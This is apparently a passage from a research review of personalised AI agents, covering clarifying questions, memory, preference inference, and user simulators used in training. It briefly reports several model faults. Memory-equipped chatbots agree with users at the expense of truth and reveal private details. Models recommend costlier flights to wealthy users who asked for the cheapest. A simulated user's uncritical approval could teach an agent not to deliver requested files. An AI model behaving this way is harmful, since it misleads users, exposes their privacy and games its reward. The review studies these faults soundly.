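PPP's agent learned when to ask questions. After training, it asked questions on 100% of vague coding tasks, up from 50%, and still rarely asked when requests were precise. It also got better at following the eight preferences used only in testing. When four other models simulated the user, its coding task score stayed between 54.66 and 58.06.

Sun and colleagues then gave the agent 100 full repair tasks, in which it had to fix the bug as well as find it. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell from 55.8% to about 53% on precise ones. Training an agent to interact may slightly reduce its success on precise requests, but this agent had practised only finding functions, so the narrow training could also explain the fall.

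They also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents on the same 100 tasks:

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

Participants rated the PPP agent almost as highly as GPT-5, even though it solved 14 fewer problems in every 100. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and in 79% of cases participants thought it asked about the right number. Some complained that its questions were too generic or that it kept asking for details they didn't have. It also asked more questions that took real effort to answer, although its training was meant to discourage them.

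These ratings are good evidence that people value more than a finished task. But the study didn't include the agent trained on the task reward alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the user rewards. Participants could also see the full problem description and a correct fix, which a programmer with a real bug wouldn't have.

### Phone agents on personal screens

An agent can also neglect users by handling their personal content badly. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, gave six phone agents the same kinds of task on apps filled with the posts, chats and playlists of ten made-up users, with 120 tasks per user.

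The agents succeeded 50.0% of the time on average. Their success rate was 59.3% when the instruction named the target and 40.7% when the target was implicit, meaning the instruction only described it, for example as a gardening post asking for flower ideas. The user still said what they wanted, so the gap reflects difficulty in recognising the item from its description, not in guessing an unstated wish.

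Average success ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another. Agents were about 12 percentage points less likely to complete a step on a screen with personal content than on one that looked the same for everyone. They often opened a similar item before reaching the right one.

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two stages. The first was SFT on recorded demonstrations. The second, RePAIR, is a form of GRPO that compares attempts at the same task on two users' phones and rewards only the steps that involve personal content.

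| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 47.5% | 55.1% | 64.5% |
| Tasks completed for all ten users | 22.5% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Steps completed on shared screens | 74.6% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Steps completed on personal screens | 67.6% | 71.9% | 77.7% |

SFT improved the agent on personal screens, but it helped four times as much on shared ones. The number of tasks that succeeded for every user fell slightly, from 27 to 24 out of 120. The agent improved mainly on what all users have in common, which is a milder form of neglect than in PPP.

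Rewarding the personal steps then raised overall success by 9.4 points. Here, attention to the user and success at the task went together, since an agent that opens the wrong person's chat fails at both. Some of the gain may come from more training, but increasing the number of training users from one to eight raised success by 9.7 points after ten rounds, so the variety of users probably mattered too.

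### More accurate agents take longer

*PSPA-Bench* compared 11 phone agents on personalised tasks and concluded that personalisation makes the trade-off between accuracy and efficiency sharper. On the most complex tasks, Mobile-Agent E completed 46.8% of the required steps and AppAgent 37.3%. But Mobile-Agent E took about 2.4 times as long as AppAgent and cost 3.4 times as much. It uses several cooperating models and checks its own work, which adds time.

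The comparison doesn't show that personalisation caused the trade-off. Every task was personalised, so there were no tasks without personalisation to compare against, and the agents also differ in many other ways. Extra time didn't always help. The agent Self-Refine was even slower than Mobile-Agent E but completed only 30.8% of the steps.

The benchmark also separates steps that depend on the user's preferences, such as choosing a price range, from steps that every user needs. Agents that completed more steps overall generally also completed more of the preference steps. Some of this correlation is automatic because the overall score includes the preference steps, but there is no sign that agents sacrificed one for the other.

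Memory can improve both accuracy and speed. After Mobile-Agent E practised on earlier tasks, its step completion rate on medium-complexity tasks rose by 6.7 percentage points and it took about 10% less time. The agent may have learned as much about the apps as about the users, who were synthetic. But Xu and colleagues point out that personalisation often needs extra storage and computation.

Training an agent to contact the user less can reduce the number of tasks it solves. When Yao and colleagues removed BAO's penalties, their 4B agent solved two more of the 78 FunctionGym tasks but spent a much larger share of its turns contacting the user. On TelepathyGym, removing the penalties increased contact and lowered the final score. The conflict between task success and limiting contact therefore depends on whether the agent can find the missing information elsewhere.

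### When the wish makes the task harder

A conflict is hardest to avoid when a preference adds a requirement to the task. A user who wants a vegan dinner without nuts, delivered by six, has fewer suitable restaurants than someone who will eat anything.

In PrefDisco, Li and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the models' answers. It was 65.2% with no preferences, 61.8% when models received the preferences in advance, and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Two-thirds of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred without any conversation. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, by 12.1% on AIME competition problems, but rose by 5.4% on a commonsense test.

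PrefDisco suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics may make models rely on a few methods, so they fail when a user's preference rules those methods out. For example, a beginner may need a solution without calculus. The paper didn't test this explanation by training models in different ways. If the explanation is right, training on a wider range of solutions might reduce these failures.

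Programming has a similar problem. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on coding tasks with added style instructions, such as keeping lines short or limiting the number of branches, that weren't meant to change what the program did. On realistic programming tasks, one added instruction reduced the share of working solutions by an average of 2.5%, and five reduced it by 5.8%. When the five instructions were given one at a time instead of together, the reduction was 9.3%, though the models followed more of the instructions.

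Claude 4 Opus, however, solved slightly more of these tasks with five instructions given at once than with none. Changing what a program does is riskier than changing its style. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), requests to change a program's underlying logic caused the greatest loss of correctness, with regression rates between 7.3% and 34.0%.

An agent can make a task harder by the way it follows a harmless user preference. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) found that a preference for short answers can lead models to skip reasoning they need and make factual errors. A model could avoid this by working through the problem before writing a short answer.

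How a developer adds the user's preferences also affects task completion. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), several methods that rewrote the user's prompt raised personalisation scores by 0.81 to 1.53 points but lowered task completion by 0.54 to 1.06. A rewriter trained for the purpose also improved personalisation, with little loss in task completion.

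Where a conflict remains, users don't all want the same compromise. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used people's choices between responses to estimate how much they value accuracy. Of these users, 16% gave it no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. A single setting for everyone would therefore suit many people badly. However, the study only covered written responses. Someone who tolerates an error in a chatbot's answer may be much less forgiving when an agent spends their money on the wrong dinner.

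## How can an agent adapt to a user without overfitting to one preference?

Suppose a user's last three dinners were all cheap and all came from nearby restaurants. The user might prefer cheap food or nearby restaurants. If an agent starts with a 50% probability for each explanation, it should still be at 50% after the three dinners, because both explanations predict them equally well.

The user then orders an expensive dinner from nearby. Suppose someone who likes cheap food would do this with probability 0.1, and someone who likes nearby food with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives

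$$P(\text{likes near}\mid\text{fourth dinner}) = \frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 0.5} \approx 0.89.$$

An agent that had concluded after three dinners that the user likes cheap dinners would now probably be wrong. Thirty more dinners of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because they would also have fit both explanations.

Settling early on one explanation also makes the agent slow to learn. If it had put 99% on "likes cheap", it would still be at about 93% after the expensive dinner, and "likes near" would become the likelier explanation only after three such dinners. If it had ruled out "likes near" completely, the probability of that explanation would stay at zero however many such dinners it saw.

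The agent often doesn't have to choose between the explanations. As long as a cheap restaurant nearby is open, ordering from it suits both. The choice matters only when the options are a cheap dinner from across town and an expensive one from round the corner. If the agent uses the earlier ask-or-act threshold of 90%, it should then ask even at 89%.

Preferences also change. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, a memory system for agents, describe what an ideal memory would calculate. For a finite list of possible preferences, the calculation is

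$$b_{\text{new}}(z) \propto p(o \mid z)\sum_{z'} p(z \mid z')\, b_{\text{old}}(z').$$

Here $z$ is the user's current preferences, $z'$ is their preferences at the last interaction, and $o$ is the agent's latest observation. The agent gives each possibility probability $b_{\text{old}}$ before that observation and $b_{\text{new}}$ after it. The sum accounts for a possible change of preference since the last interaction, and the first factor then adds the new evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the user switches between the two preferences before the next dinner, the 89% drops to 81% before the agent sees that dinner. Without new evidence, the probability would gradually return to 50%.

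### Wrong guesses and misused preferences

Inferring the wrong preference is only one way to fail. An agent can also learn something true about its users and misuse it:

- It can apply a preference in the wrong context, such as ordering the user's usual chilli dish for a guest.
- It can act on a stale preference, such as ordering beef for someone who has given up meat.
- It can treat a mild preference as a rule, and reject an excellent restaurant because it is ten minutes further away.
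- It can impose the average preference on everyone, because most of the people in its training data liked nearby food.

Over-personalisation means applying a known or guessed preference where it doesn't belong. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gives each fact about a user one of three roles, based on how strongly it should affect the agent's choice. The agent should ignore the fact, let it support a choice, or let it dominate. In a dinner order, for example, a nut allergy dominates, while a liking for nearby restaurants only supports a choice. Two people assigned these roles without seeing the benchmark's answers, and after they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the benchmark's 86.3% of the time.

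Language models often fail to recognise when a response gives a preference too much weight. Liu and colleagues found that four models recognised only 10.6% to 42.6% of such responses as faulty, compared with 62.8% to 90.7% of responses based on an unsupported inference. Researchers who measure over-personalisation often use a language model as the judge, so they may well miss cases where an agent has turned a mild preference into a rule.

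### Memory can make an agent use too much

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with memory for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and giving much the same answer to different questions. It uses 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. Every memory system tested lowered the score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without memory.

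These results are for GPT-4o-mini. Higher scores are better, and the last column comes from a separate test of how well each system recalls past conversations.

| Memory system | Overall score | Unrelated questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.10 | 99.94 | – |
| Plain retrieval of past text | 55.96 | 77.61 | 48.72 |
| Mem0 | 46.32 | 48.15 | 6.10 |
| MemU | 40.46 | 37.97 | 56.77 |
| MEMOS | 41.86 | 42.74 | 77.92 |

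A chatbot with no memory can hardly bring up irrelevant personal details, so adding memory was bound to lower scores somewhat. The scores also don't measure memory's other benefits. But good recall alone doesn't explain over-personalisation. Mem0 recalled the least and still over-personalised more than plain retrieval, while MEMOS recalled much more than MemU and over-personalised slightly less.

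One cause is that the memory systems returned personal details even for unrelated questions. The models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Searching for similar text can't fully solve this, because a memory can be similar to a request without being relevant. "Book a restaurant for my client" closely resembles the user's past restaurant bookings, but the client may hate Sichuan food. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the retrieved memories, but this helped only a little and often made the useful personalisation worse.

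Among newer models, the effect of memory varies. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built 200 synthetic users from more than a million real social media events, and gave each model either the user's whole history or a short memory the model had written from it. On tasks where the right behaviour was to hold back, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% with the whole history and 71.0% with the memory. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% with the whole history and 69.9% with the memory. In one of these tasks, where the history included something sensitive such as a divorce, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers with the whole history and 6.5% with the memory.

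Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, has expired. GPT-5.5 still relied on the old interest in 25.7% of cases with its written memory and in 51.4% with Mem0. A search can find facts on the right topic, but a separate step is needed to check whether they are still true.

They were much stricter when they built the users' profiles. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit actions, such as likes, or 50 from implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. Each implicit action earned half a point, so reaching 50 took 100 of them. That works for a social media feed with thousands of events per user, but someone who orders dinner once a week would take almost two years to place 100 orders. An agent with so little evidence should draw tentative conclusions instead of waiting for proof.

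### Deciding what applies before answering

A model may be able to tell that a preference is irrelevant and use it anyway. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, gave models a request and a list of the user's preferences. On the BenchPreS dataset, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the irrelevant preferences when asked only which ones applied. But when it was asked to write the response, its responses strongly reflected them, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

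They then asked for both, first a label of "Apply" or "Suppress" for each preference and then the response. This reduced leakage in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but by very different amounts. These are the BenchPreS scores out of 10, where fulfilment measures how well the response uses the preferences that do apply:

| Model | Leakage, response only | Leakage, labels first | Fulfilment, response only | Fulfilment, labels first |
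|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 7.05 | 7.44 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 7.16 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 7.85 | 8.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 8.23 | 6.81 |

The labels usually got worse when the model also had to write a response afterwards. Ministral-3-8B correctly rejected 84% of the irrelevant preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write a response.

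To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying preference $i$:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress}).$$

These scores rose when the models were about to write a response, but relevant preferences still scored higher than irrelevant ones about as reliably as before. The models could therefore still distinguish the two, and the problem was a general bias towards "Apply".

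This kind of bias is easy to correct by subtracting a constant from every score. Suppose the agent is ordering for a guest, so the user's spending limit applies but their love of chilli doesn't. When the model only has to label the preferences, chilli scores −1 and the limit scores 3. When it also has to place the order, the scores rise to +1 and 5. Subtracting 2 from both makes the model reject the chilli and keep the limit. Jang and colleagues estimated one such constant on separate data, and subtracting it reduced leakage while mostly preserving fulfilment.

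A developer could also make the decision in a separate call that never mentions an order, and pass on only the preferences it keeps. Lu and colleagues do something similar. A small trained model reads the user's history and the current request, then writes a short list of relevant beliefs for the agent. Each belief comes with its evidence, the situations it covers, and whether it is still active. For example, a belief based on an order for oat milk might cover "this delivery only". Their system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks, and based on their tests, they attribute the gain in answering questions to selecting beliefs for the request. They didn't check the facts in the examples that trained the small model, so it may have learned to write some false beliefs.

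The same gap between judging and acting appears when a preference is uncertain. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between replies in 500 conversations. When the user's preference was settled, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When later remarks had made the preference uncertain, they chose that reply only 8.5% of the time and mostly chose replies that asked, checked or offered alternatives.

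Eight models acted mainly on the user's old preference in 59% of cases where that preference was uncertain, and in 52% of cases where the user had already revised it. Yet in a multiple-choice test, they picked a suitable reply to an uncertain preference 82.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dey and colleagues also tried several kinds of prompt, including one that told the model to reason about the preference first, but none worked consistently. The prompts tended to make models more cautious in general, including about settled preferences. These results seem less encouraging than those from labelling first, though the tasks were different. Requiring a model to give each preference a definite label may work better than asking it to think the preference over.

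### When the profile outweighs the instruction

A user's explicit instruction should determine what an agent recommends, but it doesn't always. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), 13 models recommended flights, health insurance and PhD programmes to 32 made-up users. The models could look up personal details or read emails, and for each request they recommended five options from the same catalogue of 200. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income users who made the same requests.

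That is clearly wrong when the user has asked for the cheapest flight, though it could otherwise be reasonable if wealthier people want better seats. For such requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users, a gap of $208. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes this gap as the amount above the cheapest option. The cheapest flight in the catalogue cost $91, so the wealthy users' recommendations averaged $245 more than the cheapest option, although some excess is unavoidable in a list of five. The gap between the groups was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

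A numerical price limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and almost closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat "cheapest" as meaning "cheapest for someone like you". If so, a developer shouldn't rely on the model to interpret the word. Ordinary code can sort the flights by price, and the agent can use the profile only to choose between flights that cost the same.

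Hiding personal details is a less reliable fix. Blocking financial information removed most of the gap, but blocking only employment information sometimes widened it, because the models could still work out who was wealthy.

Having less information also led some models to infer too much. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it nearly always chose the two about money, and the gap between wealthy and low-income users was $175. The gap was $91 when it had the whole inbox. An agent can overfit to a few striking facts about a user, just as it can to three cheap dinners.

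A user's instruction should override the agent's guesses about their preferences, but not everything in their profile. If someone with a nut allergy asks for the cheapest dinner, the agent should order the cheapest one without nuts.

### Learning preferences and choosing between them

In *ADAPTARENA*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) treat learning preferences and picking the right one as separate problems. They invented ten users with 12 preferences each, such as driving or cycling. An AI agent played each user and carried out one web task per preference, giving each user a history of 12 recorded runs. The researchers then tested agents on 480 new tasks that needed one or two of those preferences but didn't mention them.

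The table shows how often two of the six models succeeded with different information about the user:

| Information given to the agent | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 7.71% | 7.92% |
| Preference inferred from the two most similar past runs | 15.62% | 11.67% |
| Profile inferred from all past runs | 17.71% | 14.17% |
| Full, correct profile | 68.33% | 41.87% |
| Only the relevant preference | 82.92% | 62.92% |

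For Gemini 3 Pro, replacing the inferred profile with the correct one added about 51 points, so learning the preferences was the biggest problem. Removing the irrelevant preferences added another 15 points, because the model no longer had to choose which ones applied. Even then, it failed to carry out 17% of tasks. For GPT-5-mini, removing the irrelevant preferences added 21 points, but it still failed 37% of tasks.

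Two people who watched 60 of the recordings identified the preference 85.83% of the time on average, so the histories did contain the evidence. The inferred profiles covered about half of the true preferences, but for Gemini 3 Pro they produced only a sixth of the gain that the correct profile did. Half of the tasks needed two preferences, which explains some of the shortfall, and vague or mistaken entries may explain more.

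Real users' histories are probably harder to learn from than AdaptArena's recordings. Each recording came from an agent told to act on one particular preference. A real user's dinner choices may fit both a preference for cheap food and a preference for nearby food.

### Checking a guess against more behaviour

*PREDICT* gives an agent a way to test its guesses. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, have a language model infer a user's preferences from examples in three steps:

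1. **Refine.** The agent does the task using its current guess. If the result differs from what the user did, the model revises the guess to explain the difference, up to three times.
2. **Break down.** The model splits a compound preference into parts. "Cheap food from nearby" would become "cheap food" and "food from nearby", so the agent could drop one and keep the other.
3. **Validate.** The model scores each part against several of the user's examples, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong support. The agent drops any part whose average is below 0.25.

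They tested the method in a grid world, where simulated users collected objects with colours and shapes they liked, and on writing emails and summaries for users simulated by GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is an agent that knows no preferences and 100 is one that knows them all, validation added 7.0 points in the grid world and 1.6 and 5.2 points on the writing tasks. Breaking preferences down didn't clearly improve the results, but it made them vary less between runs. The full method used about six times as many tokens as a basic version.

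In the grid world, the full PREDICT method scored 66.2 points more than behaviour cloning, which did barely better than an agent that knew nothing about the user's preferences. The comparison favours PREDICT because its agent had a planner that could collect the right objects once it knew the preferences. Still, copying up to five of a user's runs evidently taught the cloned agent very little about what that user liked. On the writing tasks, showing the model the user's past texts worked as well as PREDICT or better, and combining the two worked best.

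This kind of validation wouldn't fully solve the dinner problem. If each of the three cheap dinners scores +2 for "likes cheap" and the expensive one scores −2, the average is 1 and the preference easily passes. The Bayesian calculation gives it only 11%, because the cheap dinners also came from nearby and so don't favor either explanation. A better check would compare how likely each dinner is under the two explanations. The user may also like both cheap and nearby food, in which case PREDICT would be right to keep both preferences.

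### Keeping several explanations

An agent can keep rival explanations by storing a probability for each. *Value of Information* (2026) has a language model list possible facts about the user, give each a probability, and revise the numbers after every answer. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the method first predicts the answer:

$$p(y \mid q, b) \approx \sum_\theta p(y \mid q,\theta)\, b(\theta),$$

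where $q$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, $\theta$ is one explanation of what the user wants, and $b(\theta)$ is its current probability.

Suppose an agent thinks a user is equally likely to prefer cheap food or nearby food, and considers asking whether they would pay more for a restaurant closer to home. Someone who prefers nearby food would say yes 90% of the time, and someone who prefers cheap food 20% of the time, so the agent should expect a yes with 55% probability. The question is informative because a yes would raise the probability that the user prefers nearby food to 82%, and a no would lower it to 11%. Asking "Would you like a cheap dinner from nearby?" would be useless, because both kinds of user would say yes.

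Language models aren't reliable at this arithmetic. *BED-LLM* (2025) warns that simply putting the history in the prompt often produces beliefs that contradict what the user has already said or done. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games against an opponent at first updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but followed it less closely as the games went on. A developer could ask the model only for the explanations and the likelihood of each observation under them, and do the multiplication in ordinary code. The result would still depend on the model's estimates, but the calculation would always include the fourth dinner.

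The agent also has to keep track of unlikely possibilities to apply the ask-or-act rule. If there is a 5% chance that the user is allergic to nuts, the agent should avoid the satay or ask about allergies. An agent that kept only its best guess, "no allergy", would do neither.

### Many users and one average

Training can impose a single preference before the agent has met the user. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two options, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

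$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that someone prefers $A$ to $B$, and $r$ is the model's score for each option. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer an expensive dinner from nearby and 40 prefer a cheap one from across town. The best fit scores the nearby dinner about 0.41 higher. An agent that maximises the score then orders the nearby dinner for everyone, including the 40 who prefer the cheap one.

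Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden variable $z$ that describes the user, so the score becomes $r(A,z)$. An encoder reads a few of one user's choices and produces a probability distribution over $z$, instead of a single guess. For each choice, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\bigl[\log p(y \mid A,B,z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

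where $D_h$ is the set of choices from user $h$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $y$ is the option the user picked, and $p(z)$ is the distribution the model assumes before it knows anything about the user. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second penalises moving away from the starting distribution, which discourages the encoder from drawing strong conclusions from weak evidence.

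On language datasets with conflicting preferences, the method predicted users' choices 10% to 25% more accurately than earlier methods. Poddar and colleagues also used the uncertainty in $z$ to pick the comparisons that would reveal the most about a new user, so they had to ask fewer questions.

The second term can also do too much. If it outweighs the first, the encoder gives every user the same distribution, $z$ carries no information, and the model is back to the average. Later researchers have tried to make the approach more dependable:

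- *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives $z$ more influence when the evidence about the user is clear and less when it is uncertain. That is sensible for a new user, for whom something close to the average is the best available guess.
- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) estimates a whole distribution for the probability that the user prefers one option. Three nearby dinners out of four and 30 out of 40 both suggest 75%, but the second estimate is much more certain, and a single number would hide the difference.
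- *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that the 2024 method's training broke down numerically in two simulated environments. Its own methods predicted the choices of unseen users more accurately.

These methods learn from comparisons, but a phone agent's history usually records only what the user picked. To use the methods, a developer would also have to save the options the user saw and passed over, such as the other restaurants on the screen. Restaurants the user never scrolled to wouldn't count as rejected.

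### Testing on new preferences

An agent can also overfit to the preferences in its training data. PPP's agent improved on eight preferences it had not seen in training, but those concerned how to ask questions. Dey and colleagues tested the harder skill of deciding when to rely on a preference. They trained four open models with GRPO, rewarding suitable and acceptable replies. For new users, the share of replies with a suitable approach rose from 48.0% to 55.5%, still 11.5 points below the share for users like those in training.

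The researchers suspected that the models had learned superficial cues, so they added a reward based on a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity which approach the model is about to take. The reward was higher when the predicted mix of approaches was close to what people had preferred in that situation. This raised the score on new users to 65.5% and cut the drop from 11.5 points to 6.5. Language models wrote the conversations and judged the replies, so the gain could be smaller with real people.

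Besides testing an agent on new users, a developer should give it pairs of requests from the same person. For example, a user who loves chilli might say "order dinner for Friday" and "order dinner for my guest on Friday". An agent that applies that preference to every order can pass the first request, and one that ignores the user's profile can pass the second. Neither agent would pass if credit required getting both requests right.

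## Do agents trained with simulated users adapt to real ones?

Agents that learn to ask questions and follow preferences mostly practise with a language model that plays the user. Whether this practice helps real people depends on the simulator. In the most direct test so far, people preferred a writing assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real conversations, but had no preference for one trained with a model that was only told to act like a user. There is much less evidence from people about agents that operate software.

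### How a simulated user works

A developer gives the simulator a goal that the agent can't see, such as "green curry for Friday at seven, no nuts", and rules for revealing it. The simulator might open with "order dinner for Friday" and mention nuts only if the agent asks about allergies, much as UserBench does with travel preferences. Afterwards, a program or another language model scores the agent's actions against the hidden goal. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text simulators for agents, classifies the user's reply as something the agent receives after an action, like a new screen.

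Training with people instead of simulated users would take far too long. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 training steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 51,200 conversations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an expected time of 35 to 40 minutes for a person to complete four customer service conversations. At that pace, the training run would take people about 8,000 hours.

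### A hidden goal can be another fixed target

In τ-bench, the simulated customer has a written goal. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the single correct outcome exactly and the agent has given the user all the required information. With any reward that accepts only one result, an agent would fail if it ordered red curry when the hidden goal was green curry, even if the user would like the red just as much.

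In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people take the simulator's place in τ-bench and judge the results. The participants considered 70.6% of the runs that scored zero to be successful, and 33% of the runs with full marks to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the zero-scoring runs that people considered successful were probably valid alternative solutions. Others may have contained mistakes that the person didn't notice, since a customer who forgets the second of two requests can be happy with a result that fails the database check.

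A language model judge can accept more than one good result, but an agent can then learn the habits of the judge and the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two judge models saw the hidden goal and scored each conversation. These are the average scores out of 100:

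| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with role-play gained 20 points with its usual simulator but only 12 with the other. Even the 12-point gain may be overstated, because the judges that scored it had also supplied the training reward, and when people later compared this assistant with the untrained one on writing tasks, they chose each about half the time.

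### Too forthcoming, too patient and too easily pleased

Simulated customers tend to reveal too much at once. A person might start with "I need help with a return", while a simulator supplies a name, email address, order number and date. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on real conversations doesn't necessarily fix this. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

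Simulators are also more polite and patient than people. GPT-4o used polite language in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People complained and accused the agent of being ridiculous, while GPT-4o more often tried another approach. An agent trained only with GPT-4o therefore gets little practice at calming someone down or interpreting curt messages.

Simulators sometimes drift out of the user's role. UserLM-8B occasionally opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A real user who wanted an overlay for a computer game complained that it was "not updating", while the simulated version of this user named the faulty function call and wrote replacement code. Across all sessions, that simulator included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often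 as real users did, giving the agent help that most customers can't provide.

A simulated user's standards can also be inconsistent. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If developers used that approval as a reward, the agent would learn that it didn't have to deliver the files.

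Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also give a debatable example of a simulator changing its goal. A real user asked for ideas for a YouTube channel and picked alternate history. The simulated user, talking to a different agent, picked internet mysteries, and the researchers' judge marked this as a major departure. But the opening request left the topic open, and both users were choosing from suggestions. Judging a simulator against one person's recorded choice can penalise a valid alternative, as action matching does for agents.

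### How much simulated and human users disagree

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. As simulated users, most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people made the tasks harder, apparently because they couldn't follow the instructions for the role. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic users.

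Seshadri and colleagues used only 18 retail tasks but recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated user. They chose three tasks at each of six success levels, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs, so the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%.

That gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded. The average error across the levels of simulated success was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this error probably comes from sorting tasks by only five runs, since a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing all five.

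The groups of people drew from the same tasks, so luck in choosing tasks can't explain the differences between them. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a developer who tests with one simulated user would never see. The simulator's average error was also larger for the second group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

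Agents also failed for different reasons with simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with real users. Real users more often misread the task or left part of it out. Training with a simulator that rarely makes these mistakes gives the agent little incentive to learn to check whether the user has forgotten something.

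Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest errors by limiting politeness. A prompt that Zhou, Sun and colleagues based on their own findings made some behaviour more realistic but lowered GPT-5-mini's overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

A simulator could sound unlike a person and still teach useful skills. Suh and colleagues therefore propose judging a simulator by how well the assistant trained with it serves people. They asked 283 participants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement on a topic they chose. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants and continued with the one they preferred.

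The assistant trained with role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play one. These modest gains are the clearest evidence that a better simulator can produce an assistant people prefer. The researchers trained only one assistant per simulator, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

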